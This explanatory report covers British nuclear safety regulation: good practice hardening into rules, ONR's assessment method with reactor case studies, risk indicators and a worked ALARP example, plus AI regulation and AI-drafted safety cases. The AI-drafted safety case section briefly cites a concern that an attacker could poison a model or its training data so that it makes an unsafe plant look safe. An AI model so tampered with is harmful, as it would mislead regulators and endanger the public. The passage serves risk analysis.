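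Fingleton (2025), in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, describes how good practice comes to be treated as a requirement. Inspectors call it an "expectation" and treat it as a starting point. Dutyholders then follow it exactly because they think this is the easiest way to get approval, especially when they lack the expertise to defend an alternative. Some people in the industry call it "regulatory good practice". The newest plant, which may have gone further than it needed to, can then become the benchmark for the next one, and each time this happens standards rise even if the risk has not changed.

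The review's clearest example is the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, which Hitachi-GE submitted for assessment in Britain. Its spent fuel pool was on the operating deck, as is standard for this type of reactor. Some ONR inspectors objected, citing a 30 cm lift limit at Sizewell B as good practice, although that plant has a fundamentally different design. One of the alternatives raised was a ramp that needed a structure 230 metres long. ONR eventually accepted the original design, but only after the dispute had taken significant time and money.

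The same reactor also gained expensive air filters during the assessment. According to the review, they reduced emissions by the equivalent of one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit.

Dutyholders also cause some of the hardening. One told the review that it had rejected modular manufacturing, which could have saved substantial time and money, partly because it thought the regulator would dislike the change. The regulator said nobody had asked it about this. By contrast, the Atomic Weapons Establishment used the flexibility available to argue for less onerous earthquake protection at a new facility, and saved about £94 million and nine months.

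### Britain's attempt to reverse the drift

John Fingleton, an economist and former head of the Office of Fair Trading, led the government's review, which appeared in November 2025 with 47 recommendations. According to ONR's summary in Innovation News Network's *Reforming nuclear regulation* (2026), its central finding was that the regulatory framework had become more process-heavy than the risks warranted. Fingleton also concluded that guidance meant to support proportionate decisions had "become prescriptive".

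In Recommendation 7, on the wording of guidance, Fingleton wanted regulators to return the SAPs and technical guides to their role as advice to inspectors, and to focus on safety principles rather than particular ways of implementing them. Dutyholders would identify the relevant good practice, including from other hazardous industries, and regulators would have to keep any challenge to that choice proportionate to the risk.

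The review favoured looser wording in some places, but it also proposed something much closer to a rule, that ministers direct regulators to treat very low risks as ALARP unless there were strong reasons not to. These positions may be compatible, because a company that wants freedom in how it designs a plant may also want certainty about when it can stop improving it.

The UK government accepted all 47 recommendations in principle. In *Building our nuclear nation* (March 2026), it promised to carry them out by the end of 2027, subject to how long legislation takes. It told regulators that guidance should be "a flexible tool, not a checklist" and confirmed that dutyholders are responsible for identifying good practice.

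ONR had already set up a team to review its policies and correct misunderstandings about good practice, partly through workshops for inspectors and industry, according to its *Government regulators and industry unite on new efficient regulatory principles* (2026). On 30 September 2026 it published its policy *Using relevant good practice in regulatory judgement*. In its announcement, reproduced with Wangmo's *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (2026), ONR emphasises that relevant good practice is a regulatory concept that the law does not prescribe. Inspectors can draw on sources including official codes of practice, international standards and methods from outside the nuclear industry. ONR says the policy does not lower safety standards.

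Old habits of wording may take longer to change. The UK government's *10th CNS UK national report*, written for an international convention on nuclear safety, states that licensees "must demonstrate that they are meeting relevant good practice". A dutyholder could reasonably conclude from that "must" that good practice is compulsory, even if guidance elsewhere carefully explains that it is not.

Progress on the wider programme has been mixed. Wangmo reports that the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, found significant headway on only 10 of the 47 recommendations by late September. Some government clarifications were more than 90 days late.

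Critics of the reform can reply, with some force, that some of the caution that looks wasteful in a single case may have helped to produce the British nuclear industry's safety record. The review itself calls that record excellent and says that most of the organisations it consulted stressed the regulators' credibility. The benefit of caution is hard to weigh against the cost of, say, an unnecessary filter, because nobody can identify the accidents that inspectors' earlier requests prevented.

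The evidence for the drift is also hard to check, because Fingleton deliberately left the responses and the supporting evidence for the case studies unreferenced so that people could speak openly. The examples are striking, but they do not show how often inspectors treat guidance as binding, or how much of the cost of British reactors this explains. The government names another cause of high costs, the 22-year gap between Sizewell B's first chain reaction and the start of building at Hinkley Point C, during which much of the skilled workforce left or retired.

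The review did not propose to abandon good practice or weaken the legal limits on radiation doses. But looser guidance relies more on individual inspectors' judgement, and experienced inspectors are scarce. The Environment Agency called securing enough nuclear expertise "critical" in its reply to ministers, quoted in World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026). Without that expertise, inspectors will probably fall back on whatever checklists are available.

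### Two regulators that changed style

For drones, Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) has moved the other way, towards more structure. Previously, operators whose flights were too risky for the basic rules wrote an operating safety case, in which they described the operation and made their own argument that it was safe. On 23 April 2025 the CAA replaced this with UK SORA, its version of an international method called the Specific Operations Risk Assessment.

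Under UK SORA, the operator follows a fixed sequence. The operator first scores the risk to people on the ground, using the drone's size and speed and the number of people living below the flight path, and then scores the risk of hitting another aircraft. Measures such as a parachute can reduce the ground score if the operator shows that they work. The two scores together give a level from I to VI, and that level determines which safety objectives the operator must meet and how strong the evidence must be. A flight that scores too high falls outside the method and needs a more demanding form of approval.

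This suits drones because the CAA deals with many operators who want to do similar things, and a small survey company cannot be expected to devise its own safety argument the way a nuclear licensee does. Operators still have some choice over how to meet each objective. However, the method scores only the dangers its authors thought of, so an unusual operation may score as safer or more dangerous than it is.

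The NRC has moved from prescribing detailed rules towards specifying outcomes. Its older regulations were written for reactors cooled by ordinary water and include limits on fuel cladding, which are of little use for a reactor whose fuel is dissolved in molten salt. In 2019 Congress told the agency to create a licensing framework for any reactor technology by the end of 2027. The NRC published its proposal, a new part of the federal nuclear regulations called Part 53, in October 2024.

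In that proposal, the designer starts from the safety functions that keep radioactive material in place and works out what each piece of equipment has to do, so no single cladding temperature limit applies to every reactor. The proposal still sets fixed limits on the consequences of an accident, including a limit of 25 rem (250 millisieverts) on the dose to someone at the site's inner boundary during the worst two hours of a design basis accident. The NRC can use the same dose limit for very different reactors because it concerns people rather than equipment. But its reviewers will have to judge a different set of design criteria for each reactor, which takes more skill than applying section 50.46 again.

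The CAA had many similar applicants and the NRC expected a few very different ones, so the two changes are consistent with each other.

### When to move from principles to rules

Schuett and colleagues recommend that governments begin regulating frontier AI mainly with high-level principles, while regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers follow them. They say governments should also urgently build up regulators' expertise, and that the approach should probably become more rule-based over time. For each requirement, they ask how specific it should be at most, and then who should specify it. They apply these questions to nine safety practices, including model evaluations, security controls and incident-related reporting.

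Their advice depends on seven assumptions, and they accept that relying more heavily on rules might be better if these do not hold. The assumptions can therefore help in judging when to move towards rules. The right-hand column below is an interpretation of what would have to change in each case.

| Assumption behind starting with principles | Change that would favour rules |
| --- | --- |
| The risks are poorly understood and change quickly | Researchers can explain how the harm arises, and the explanation stays stable |
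| Many safety practices are new | A practice has a record of working for several developers |
| Developers are best placed to invent safety practices | Outside experts can specify the practice just as well |
| Developers' incentives differ from the public interest | Developers exploit vague wording and oversight fails to stop them |
| Regulators have limited expertise and information | The regulator has the staff and access to write a sound rule |
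| Regulators are better at assessing practices than at setting detailed rules | The regulator has judged enough cases to see what good ones share |
| Developers can cope with uncertainty about what is required | Smaller companies enter and need a clear target |

Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators know too little to write detailed rules, but regulators also need expertise to judge each developer's own solution under principles. The paper's answer is close oversight and rapid hiring. If neither happens, a principle such as "keep the system secure" in effect lets the developer judge its own compliance. A crude rule may then be safer than a good principle, because a weak regulator can at least enforce it. But a developer could comply fully with a rule based on a bad test, which could give everyone false confidence.

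Regulators don't need to turn every principle into a rule at once, and Schuett and colleagues say some requirements could be rules from the start. A duty to report serious incidents within a fixed number of days is probably a good candidate, because a regulator can check it without knowing how to make a model safe. Requiring a certain score on a particular safety test is much riskier while researchers still disagree about what the test measures.

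The cladding rule suggests that guidance with a numerical limit should also state the outcome the limit is meant to secure. The NRC requires a coolable core as well as a peak cladding temperature of no more than 2,200°F, so an assessor who learns of a new way for fuel to fail has grounds to object even when the temperature is within the limit. The number should also have a review date and an owner who can change it in less than a decade. The British experience suggests that guidance based on principles should label its examples as examples and state when they apply. If ONR's guidance had tied a lift limit to one type of reactor, an inspector would have had less reason to apply it to another.

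## Running an assessment, from scope to decision

Guidance that states principles leaves a lot to the inspector, so ONR also advises its inspectors on how to reach a judgement. The main source is guide TAG-096, in which Dallas covers the mechanics of assessment. The guide does not fix a single procedure, but an assessment usually runs in this order:

1. Establish which decision the assessment will inform.
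2. Choose the principles and standards that apply.
3. Set the depth according to hazard, novelty and uncertainty.
4. Sample the submission.
5. Question the dutyholder.
6. Compare the documents with the actual plant.
7. Rate the submission.
8. Write the report.
9. Permit the activity, permit it with follow-up work, or refuse.

Most of the examples below come from ONR's *Step 4 Assessment of Control and Instrumentation for the UK HPR1000 Reactor* (2022), in which an inspector followed TAG-096. Control and instrumentation means the sensors, computers and displays that run a reactor and shut it down in an emergency. The assessment was part of the Generic Design Assessment (GDA) of the HPR1000, a Chinese design. In a GDA, ONR examines a reactor design before, or alongside, an application for a site licence. The process takes years. After the Rolls-Royce small modular reactor finished the second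 of the three steps, ONR expected its whole GDA to take 57 months, ending in December 2026.

### Fixing the question and the standards

An assessment normally supports a decision on whether a dutyholder may start, continue, modify or stop an activity. A project or site inspector is responsible for that decision, and specialists assess the parts of the case in their own fields. For the HPR1000, the question was whether a company could build and operate the design in Britain in an acceptably safe and secure way.

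The specialists should agree at the start who will cover the boundaries between their fields, because otherwise two inspectors can each assume the other is checking the same point. A dutyholder's deadline can affect how soon ONR does the work, but not how deeply it looks.

Before reading much of the submission, the inspector should work out what a good one would contain. Dallas recommends this mainly because it reveals omissions, which are often the most serious faults and are rarely stated in the document. An inspector who expects an analysis of what happens when the control room loses power will notice if it is missing.

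The same exercise determines which principles apply. For the HPR1000, the inspector's key principles included all 27 safety-system principles in the 2014 edition. The inspector also used five technical guides and 17 national and international standards.

The dutyholder should normally have reviewed and approved the submission before the inspector assesses it. If the submission is too muddled to show that the plant is safe, the inspector can reject it and list the specific shortfalls. Before rejecting it, the inspector should consider whether it works for the dutyholder's own staff, who are its main readers.

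### Deciding where to look

Inspectors seldom read a whole safety case. They review the highest-level claims broadly and then take most of their samples from areas that are important to safety, new or uncertain. Under the ONR draft principles, the dutyholder's past performance, as known to the regulator, also affects what inspectors sample. They should take some samples from less important areas too.

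Dallas particularly recommends the "deep thin slice", in which the inspector picks a narrow subject and follows it through several layers of references to the original calculation or test. If time is short, the inspector should take fewer samples rather than shallower ones. Three or four are generally enough for a site inspection, and the inspector should normally choose them so that the dutyholder cannot offer only its best work. If a sample reveals a weakness, the inspector takes more samples and checks them only for that weakness.

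Sampling works because many faults come from a company's habits. In the HPR1000 documents, the inspector noticed several references to superseded versions of the evidence and asked about them. The company then checked all its main safety case documents on control systems and found similar errors throughout. Sampling is less likely to catch one-off mistakes, such as a wrong number in a calculation that nobody selected, and ONR relies on the dutyholder's own checks to catch those.

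### Questions, answers and the actual plant

The HPR1000 inspector sent the company regulatory queries to clarify particular points. For more serious potential shortfalls, ONR issued regulatory observations, which it published with the company's plan for resolving them.

One early problem was that the company did not properly support its claim that the design of the reactor protection system was reliable enough for its importance to safety. It merely stated that it had met the claim and cited an analysis of how the system could fail, without explaining how that analysis supported the claim. ONR held a workshop with the company, which then split its claims into smaller ones, summarised the reasoning for each and cited the exact sections of the evidence. The inspector sampled the new version and accepted its structure.

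Dallas advises caution about relying on the answers engineers give in meetings. If the point is central to the case, the dutyholder has to supply evidence. On a lesser point, the inspector can accept an assurance if, for example, it concerns fact rather than opinion. The record should name the person who gave the assurance, partly to remind them that they spoke formally for the company.

Dutyholders sometimes ask what would satisfy the inspector. The inspector can explain the legal duties and discuss options, but the dutyholder has to take responsibility for the solution. Outside contractors can do technical reviews for ONR, as they did for the HPR1000, but they cannot make ONR's regulatory decisions.

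A plant may also differ from its documents because the builders departed from the design or operators do not follow a procedure that the safety case relies on. Inspectors therefore visit the plant, preferably to check specific features. If a claimed safety measure is not in use, the site inspector decides whether to take enforcement action. A GDA often has no British plant to visit, so much of this checking has to wait. The HPR1000 inspector could still sample equipment test evidence from a reactor of the same family under construction at Fangchenggang in China.

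### When a case departs from the principles

The inspector judges a departure from the principles on its merits, by whether it achieves equivalent safety outcomes. ONR's draft suggests discussing large departures early, before the dutyholder works on a demonstration that may not succeed.

Suppose a designer proposes a small reactor with fewer emergency cooling systems than inspectors usually expect. The designer would have to show, with analysis and tests, that the fuel stays cool during the faults those systems are meant to handle. The inspector would compare how well the proposed and usual designs protect the fuel, rather than judge by the number of pumps alone.

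In practice, the freedom may be narrower than it sounds. In ONR's *New Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), a technical guide to GDA, the regulator accepts that there is no one set way to rank safety functions and equipment by importance, but reports that every company that had gone through the process had needed to change its original method. Those that started with an American two-tier system had to change the most.

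The HPR1000 company considered 82 codes and standards for its control systems and kept 34. The inspector accepted its decision to drop several Chinese standards, and several from the engineering institute IEEE, because ONR's guides already named alternatives as good practice. Dropping them may have been the right engineering choice, but it also left the company with less to justify.

### Rating the submission and making the decision

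Inspectors choose whichever of three ratings fits their findings best overall. Dallas expects most dutyholders to be operating mainly at Green.

| Rating | Typical findings | ONR's response | Effect on permission |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Green | The case generally meets good practice, with minor shortfalls at most | No formal action; feedback, and advice where useful | Recommend granting it |
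| Amber | There is a significant shortfall against good practice, or a significant or systematic failure in the quality of the case | Seek improvement, consider enforcement, and track the problem to completion | Consider withholding it |
| Red | There is a major breach of standards necessary for safety, or the case has major inadequacies that need prompt intervention | Demand improvement from the dutyholder's leaders and consider enforcement | Withhold it; if the case was meant to support continued operation, direct a shutdown |

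The rating describes the submission as the dutyholder formally made it. Later improvements prompted by ONR do not count, although answers that only clarify a point do not lower the rating. A case rated Amber could therefore still lead to permission if the dutyholder fixed it during the assessment. ONR would then follow up the failure in the dutyholder's own checks that let a poor case through.

The inspector has to state explicitly in the report how far the case meets good practice. Dallas rules out vague conclusions, such as saying that the case meets the intent of the principles. A court or public inquiry may later examine the judgement, and the inspector would then have to show that a reasonable person with suitable qualifications and experience would have done the same assessment. Good records matter because an accident may happen long after the people involved have forgotten the details.

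ONR can then give permission, require certain improvements first, give permission while tracking a plan for the remaining work, or refuse.

### How one assessment changed a reactor's control systems

The French companies EDF and AREVA submitted the UK EPR, the design now under construction at Hinkley Point C. ONR's *GDA Step 4 and Close-out for Control and Instrumentation Assessment* (2013) covers the design's control systems. ONR examined the companies' claims in Step 2, their arguments in Step 3 and their evidence in Step 4. It dealt with the remaining issues in a close-out phase.

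The inspector sampled the safety cases for three important computer-based systems, including the protection system, which shuts the reactor down in an emergency. The inspector also sampled the design standards and the overall architecture, meaning how the systems connect and whether one failure could affect several of them.

The architecture was the serious problem. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *EPR clears UK I&C regulatory issue*, the regulator warned in 2009 that it might prevent approval of the design. Computer-based systems can share a flaw and fail together, and a two-way link can let a fault in a less important system reach the protection system. EDF and AREVA responded in four ways:

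- They added a backup safety system that does not use computers.
- They made network communication from the protection system to less important systems one-way.
- They added displays and manual controls of the highest safety class.
- They claimed lower reliability for the computer-based systems.

The last change altered the safety case rather than the equipment, but it mattered, because the other protection then had to carry more of the argument. (How much reliability anyone can claim for software is a separate question.)

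The regulator closed the architecture issue in November 2010 with some actions outstanding, which turned out to be substantial. Step 4 ended with six issues specific to control and instrumentation, which the companies had to resolve before the regulator would agree to nuclear safety-related construction. One covered matters left over from the architecture issue. Another required the companies to provide design information on the new backup system and demonstrate that it was truly different from the computers it backed up. A third concerned a Siemens-based computer platform that was already becoming obsolete, although the plant had not yet been built.

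EDF and AREVA published a plan for each issue and submitted more evidence. They also proposed further changes, including different types of electronics for processing sensor signals and operating equipment. In March 2013, the inspector reported that the responses were enough to close the issues and that the design was suitable for construction as far as its control systems were concerned.

According to ONR, the companies proposed 82 design changes across the whole reactor during the GDA. ONR had agreed 28 by the end of Step 4, the main assessment. The other 54, about two-thirds, came during close-out in response to issues the assessment had raised, with control and instrumentation among the main areas. ONR's later guidance tells companies to start necessary changes themselves rather than wait for an instruction.

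ONR could not settle some questions because the detailed design did not exist yet. It passed these to the future licensee as assessment findings and tied them to project milestones. For example, the French regulator had questioned some old test records for one of the computer platforms. Before certain control cabinets could be released for delivery to the site, the licensee had to show that these doubts did not undermine the platform's safety claims.

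The HPR1000 assessment ended in a similar way, with 24 findings to carry forward. The company had found significant shortfalls in the development of its main computer platform, but the inspector recommended acceptance because the company had a suitable programme to address them. ONR can still stop the project later, because accepting a design does not allow anyone to run a reactor. But acceptance does postpone the difficult work, and a fault becomes more expensive to fix once the equipment is installed, which is a good reason to give each finding a firm milestone.

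### Assessment over a plant's life

A safety case changes as the plant does. ONR's 2026 guide on safety cases lists typical stages but does not require dutyholders to use them.

| Stage | What the safety case mainly has to show |
| --- | --- |
| Early design | The main hazards, the approach to safety, and confidence that the concept can work |
| Before construction | The detailed design meets the safety objectives |
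| Before operation | The plant as built meets the safety criteria and is ready for commissioning |
| Operation | Risks are ALARP, and staff know the limits, maintenance and training they need |
| After operation | The plant stays safe until decommissioning starts |
| Decommissioning | The dismantling tasks are safe |
| After decommissioning | The site meets the criteria for ending its licence |

The safety case for each stage should be adequate before the project enters that stage. Before construction begins, for instance, ONR needs confidence that the building's layout will not rule out safe operation. ONR may set hold points, where the project has to stop until ONR is satisfied. If a problem from an earlier stage is still open, the dutyholder has to solve it or justify continuing with a plan to solve it.

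Between stages, the licensee manages changes through its own change control process. Replacing a pump, for example, may also mean revising the operating rules, the maintenance schedule and the operators' training. ONR warns inspectors to look for the combined effect of many modifications, because the safety case can gradually stop describing the plant accurately even if each modification is acceptable by itself.

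The periodic safety review is meant to catch that kind of drift. The licensee compares the plant with current standards, checks its condition and looks ahead at least ten years. ONR would want a robust justification for an interval of more than ten years. Its example timetable for a high-hazard site runs for about five years:

- About two years before submission, the licensee has a plan for the review.
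- A year before submission, it has identified the significant improvements and started work on them.
- About nine months after submission, ONR shares its findings, if it has chosen to assess the review.
- A year after submission, ONR confirms its view, and the licensee should usually have finished any necessary safety improvements.
- Three years after submission, the licensee has completed the remaining work.

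ONR expects the licensee to act on a major safety problem immediately, without waiting for this timetable. If the licensee cannot justify running the plant for the whole next period, it needs an adequate case for the time being and a strategy for reaching a safe shutdown date. Licensees can spread the work out by reviewing different topics continuously, but they still have to bring the results together every ten years.

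### Safety cases written with AI

Nuclear companies have begun to use AI for licensing documents. Westinghouse, for example, has trained a model on its own nuclear data to support licensing work. In its 2026 guide on safety cases, ONR expects dutyholders to oversee this use of AI and to be open about where and how they used it, including for drafting text, compiling arguments or carrying out safety analysis.

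The draft principles are slightly less demanding, because disclosure applies only where the AI had a substantial influence. A company that used AI only to correct the grammar in one chapter might have to disclose that under the guide but not under the draft. Neither document bans any particular use of AI or explains how much checking is enough. The people who own a safety case still have to understand its assumptions and limits.

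In *Fission for Algorithms*, a report for the AI Now Institute, Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) object to generating these documents with AI at all. Their main argument is that licensing is meant to ensure the people responsible for a reactor understand and control its risks, and that writing the documents is part of how they come to understand them. A company that generates the text could end up with a convincing safety case and staff who never worked through the reasoning.

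Their second argument is that AI can produce convincing text with subtle errors and omissions, which reviewers may miss because people tend to trust automated output. Careful checking could take longer than writing the document without AI. They cite a 2025 NASA review in which Graydon and Lehman found no substantiated evidence that large language models could properly generate safety arguments, and no studies of how automation affects the people who supervise this kind of work.

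Guerra and Khlaaf also worry that an attacker could tamper with a model or its training data so that it makes an unsafe plant look safe, and that sensitive nuclear information could leak through an AI company's systems. ONR's two passages on AI do not deal with these security risks, although ONR has separate principles for security.

Some of the evidence in the report is now weak because AI models have improved a lot since it was gathered. The report cites tests in which models from 2024 answered fewer than half of a set of short factual questions correctly, and a study in which early-2025 AI tools made experienced programmers 19 per cent slower. It also contrasts the models' accuracy with the 95 to 99 per cent reliability it says nuclear systems need, but a wrong answer to a factual question is very different from the failure of a safety system.

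The argument about understanding holds however good the models are. Better models may make the trust problem worse, because a reviewer who rarely finds a mistake will probably stop looking carefully. The argument also applies to people. A common failing of poor safety cases, according to ONR's guide, is routine outsourcing to consultants with little practical knowledge of the equipment, and the owners of those cases may not understand them either.

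An inspector could test for this with a deep thin slice, picking a passage that AI drafted, asking the owner to explain the reasoning, and following the references to the original calculations. An owner who could not explain the passage would fall short of ONR's existing expectations, whether AI or a consultant had written it. AI could also help with the inspector's review, perhaps in a role like that of ONR's technical contractors. The inspector would still need to form expectations of the case before reading the AI's findings.

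## Judging whether the risk is low enough

A plant can carry too much risk even when its safety case is clear, complete and well supported. British nuclear inspectors compare the dutyholder's estimate of the remaining risk with published numbers, and they ask whether the dutyholder could reasonably do more to reduce it. Only the second check is the legal test, although the numbers get most of the attention.

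### Three regions of risk

The numbers come from the tolerability of risk framework, which HSE published in 1988 and ONR still uses. It divides risks into three regions. A risk in the top region is unacceptable. A risk in the middle region is tolerable as long as the dutyholder keeps it ALARP. A risk in the bottom region is broadly acceptable, which roughly means it is too small for most people to worry about.

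"Tolerable" is a weaker word than "acceptable". Guerra and Khlaaf describe tolerating a risk as being willing to live with it in return for a benefit, on the assumption that someone is controlling it properly. Residents of a town might tolerate a chemical plant on those terms, but stop tolerating it if the controls lapsed.

The boundaries between the regions are expressed as an individual's chance of being killed in a year. In ONR's draft principles, the upper boundary is 1 in 1,000 for a worker and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public. The lower boundary is 1 in a million for both. A worker who spent 40 years at the upper boundary would have about a 4 per cent chance of dying from the job, so a risk just below that boundary is still high.

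HSE based the framework on real industrial data, so ONR wants dutyholders to compare it with their best estimate of the risk. Engineers often prefer pessimistic assumptions when they design a plant, but those would make the plant look more dangerous than it is.

ONR calls the upper boundary the basic safety level and, in the 2026 draft, calls the lower one the regulatory focus level. It treats a risk above the basic safety level as unacceptable but does not automatically close the plant. An old installation may exceed the level because its designers worked to earlier standards or because it has deteriorated. ONR accepts continued operation only if the dutyholder shows that no further reduction is reasonably practicable in the short term. Inspectors should also look for a clear plan to reduce the risk as quickly as reasonably practicable. Without these, they should consider stopping or restricting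 the work.

When the estimated risk is below the regulatory focus level, inspectors should not ask for further improvements. They still have to check that the estimate is credible, which can be most of the work.

### ONR's risk indicators

A single figure for individual risk would not distinguish a plant with frequent small leaks from one with a remote chance of catastrophe. ONR therefore uses several "risk indicators", each with its own basic safety level and regulatory focus level. Indicators 1 to 3 concern radiation doses in normal operation, and indicator 4 helps to define the faults that the design must withstand. Indicators 5, 6, 8 and 9 deal with the risk from accidents. (Number 7 has gone, because ONR merged it into number 5.)

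Risk Indicator 5, the closest to the original framework, is the annual chance that radiation from an accident kills a particular person, on or off the site. Its basic safety level is 1 in 10,000 and its focus level is 1 in a million.

Risk Indicator 8 covers the radiation dose that someone outside the site could receive. The table gives ONR's draft figures, with doses in millisieverts (mSv), the usual unit for radiation's effect on the body. For scale, the average person in the UK receives about 2.6 mSv a year from all sources, according to the UK government.

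| Dose to a person off the site | Basic safety level, accidents per year | Regulatory focus level, accidents per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 to 1 mSv | 1 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 to 10 mSv | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10 to 100 mSv | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100 to 1,000 mSv | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| More than 1,000 mSv | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |

Both frequencies fall tenfold with each tenfold rise in dose, and the focus level is always one hundredth of the basic safety level.

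The frequencies are totals for the whole facility. Suppose a facility has five possible accidents that could each give someone more than 1,000 mSv, each with a frequency of 0.4 in a million a year. Each is below the focus level, but their total of 2 in a million is above it. Risk Indicator 6, for people on the site, instead applies to each accident separately. An analyst could make a plant look better on that indicator by splitting one accident into several variants, so an inspector should probably check how the analyst grouped the accidents.

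Risk Indicator 9 covers societal risk, which here means the chance that accidents at the site kill 100 or more people, immediately or eventually. The basic safety level is 1 in 100,000 a year and the focus level is 1 in 10 million. It is needed because an accident can spread its effects over so many people that nobody's individual risk looks high.

For a complex plant, the estimates come from probabilistic safety analysis. Analysts work out which combinations of equipment failures and human errors could lead to an accident, how often each might happen and how serious the result would be. To estimate doses off the site, they also have to make assumptions about the weather, where people live and whether emergency measures would work. On the site, the calculated risk can depend heavily on where workers are. If the analysis assumes that a worker spends a tenth of each shift near a hazard, the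 calculated risk may be a tenth of what it would be if the worker were there for the whole shift. ONR expects a formal control that keeps the assumption true.

### Why the indicators are not legal limits

ONR says its risk framework "has no legal status". Inspectors use it to decide where to focus and when to consider enforcement, but a poor risk figure does not by itself justify recommending a particular change. Dutyholders can choose their own risk measures, such as how often the reactor core might suffer damage, and inspectors should try to use those rather than ask for another analysis.

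The Ionising Radiations Regulations 2017 set legal limits on radiation doses in Britain. The usual annual limits are 20 mSv for an adult employee and 1 mSv for a member of the public. A regulator can enforce these limits partly because people can measure doses in normal operation. An accident frequency of once in a million years is too low to check by observing a reactor.

The early history of probabilistic analysis gives good reason to use its estimates to direct attention, even when the totals are doubtful. Guerra and Khlaaf describe the American *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, which introduced the method for nuclear plants. Its analysts had uncertain data on equipment reliability and overlooked several causes of accidents, including earthquakes and ageing. The NRC moved away from the study in 1979. In March of that year, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after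 fairly minor equipment failures and operator mistakes. The accident showed that analysts had to take much more account of human error, but it was also of a type that the study had ranked among the most probable.

### The ALARP test

The main court decision on the ALARP duty is *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), about a miner who died when the side of an underground roadway collapsed. Under this decision, the dutyholder weighs the reduction in risk from a measure against the money, time and effort it takes. The dutyholder can refuse the measure only if these are grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk, so it is still compulsory if they outweigh the reduction only somewhat.

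The UK government's March 2026 policy paper reverses the test. In its version, dutyholders take measures provided that the *benefit* is not grossly disproportionate to the cost, which would excuse them from the measures that are the best value. This is presumably a slip, but the wording matters because the government also promises in the paper to define gross disproportion in legislation. It planned to consult by the summer and settle any changes before the end of 2026.

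Calculations are mostly useful when the question is whether to go beyond relevant good practice.

A low estimate of risk does not by itself satisfy the legal duty. Suppose accidents at a plant have a 1 in 2 million chance of killing any given worker each year, and a lock on one valve would halve that chance for almost no money. The plant is already below the focus level, so an inspector following the draft would not ask for the lock. The company should still fit it, because ONR uses the focus level to decide how to spend its own time, and the law also applies to risks below that level.

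Averaging can also make a risk look lower than it is. If a plant runs at ten times its usual risk for one month, its average risk over the year is only 1.75 times the usual figure. ONR does not accept a justification based solely on averages or on the short duration of the work. It wants suitable controls, extra monitoring and, where possible, a way to reverse the operation if something goes wrong. Inspectors should be wary of a dutyholder that keeps extending the period of higher risk because the job is unfinished. Sometimes a temporary increase is worthwhile, such as when workers must break into an old containment structure during decommissioning.

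### A worked example

Suppose one possible accident at a nuclear site would kill 100 people and expose someone outside the site to a radiation dose of more than 1,000 mSv. No other accident there could do either. The company estimates the frequency of this accident at 2 in a million a year, and a £50,000 modification would cut that to 0.5 in a million a year.

The first step is to compare both figures with the indicators.

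| Indicator | Basic safety level, per year | Regulatory focus level, per year | Before: 2 in a million | After: 0.5 in a million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8: dose off the site above 1,000 mSv | 100 in a million | 1 in a million | Between the two levels | Below the focus level |
| 9: 100 or more deaths | 10 in a million | 0.1 in a million | Between the two levels | Between the two levels |

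The modified plant meets the focus level for Risk Indicator 8 but is still five times above the one for Risk Indicator 9, so an inspector could continue to ask about societal risk.

The next step is to estimate what the modification is worth over the plant's remaining 40 years:

- The accident frequency falls by 1.5 in a million a year.
- With 100 deaths per accident, this averts an average of 0.00015 deaths a year.
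- Over 40 years, it averts 0.006 deaths.
- At an illustrative £2 million per death averted, the benefit is £12,000.

The modification costs about four times its benefit. Whether that is grossly disproportionate depends on the factor by which the cost may exceed the benefit. At a factor of 10, the company would have to spend up to £120,000, so it must make the modification, but at a factor of 2 the limit would be £24,000, so it could refuse.

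The £2 million and both factors are illustrative. The modification becomes compulsory if the value per death averted is at least £4.2 million at a factor of 2, or about £830,000 at a factor of 10.

A larger factor is reasonable when a plant is closer to the basic safety level, but the two indicators give different measures of how close this plant is. Before the modification, the accident frequency is one-fiftieth of the basic safety level on Risk Indicator 8, which might suggest a low factor, and one-fifth of that level on Risk Indicator 9, which supports a higher one. Risk Indicator 9, the societal indicator, seems the better guide because the accident would kill 100 people.

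The result can depend even more on which losses are counted. An accident this serious would probably also contaminate land and force people to leave their homes. If those losses came to £1 billion, the modification would avert an average of £60,000 of them over 40 years, more than it costs. Discounting future benefits would reduce their estimated value. The frequencies are also uncertain, and if the true reduction in frequency were ten times larger, the benefit in lives alone would be £120,000.

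An inspector should therefore be suspicious of a company that presents only the £12,000 and a factor of 2. The company would be more convincing if it also showed how the answer changes under different assumptions, and whether a cheaper modification could achieve most of the same risk reduction.

### What changed in 2026

ONR's draft replaces "numerical targets" with "risk indicators", and "basic safety objectives" with "regulatory focus levels". ONR wants to make clear that dutyholders do not have to aim for the lower figures. According to its consultation document, it has also raised several of them.

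| Indicator | Lower level in 2014, mSv | Focus level in the 2026 draft, mSv |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1: normal operation, on the site | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 3: normal operation, off the site | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| 4: design basis faults, on the site | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 4: design basis faults, off the site | 0.01 | 0.1 |

The figures for normal operation are annual doses. The on-site figure is for employees who do not work directly with radiation. ONR's list of revised values does not include the indicators in the worked example, so that comparison would have had the same result under the old lower levels.

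The most disputed change raises the off-site level for normal operation from 0.02 to 0.1 mSv a year. The UK government had called the old figure "overly conservative" compared with the average dose of 2.6 mSv, and said it led regulators to impose expensive upgrades with no health benefit. ONR says it considered the doses around existing sites and modern designs, and how accurately people can measure those doses.

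The old figure follows from the 1 in a million boundary if risk is proportional to dose. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose recommendations most countries follow, uses a fatal cancer risk of about 5 per cent per sievert (1,000 mSv). On that basis, 0.02 mSv a year corresponds to a risk of 1 in a million, and the new level of 0.1 mSv to 5 in a million.

The draft describes the focus level as the boundary of the broadly acceptable region, which ONR puts at a risk of 1 in a million, but the new dose level implies a risk five times higher. ONR may well be right that inspectors should spend their time on more important matters than doses of 0.1 mSv. If so, it should say that it chose the level for practical reasons and that the level no longer matches the older boundary.

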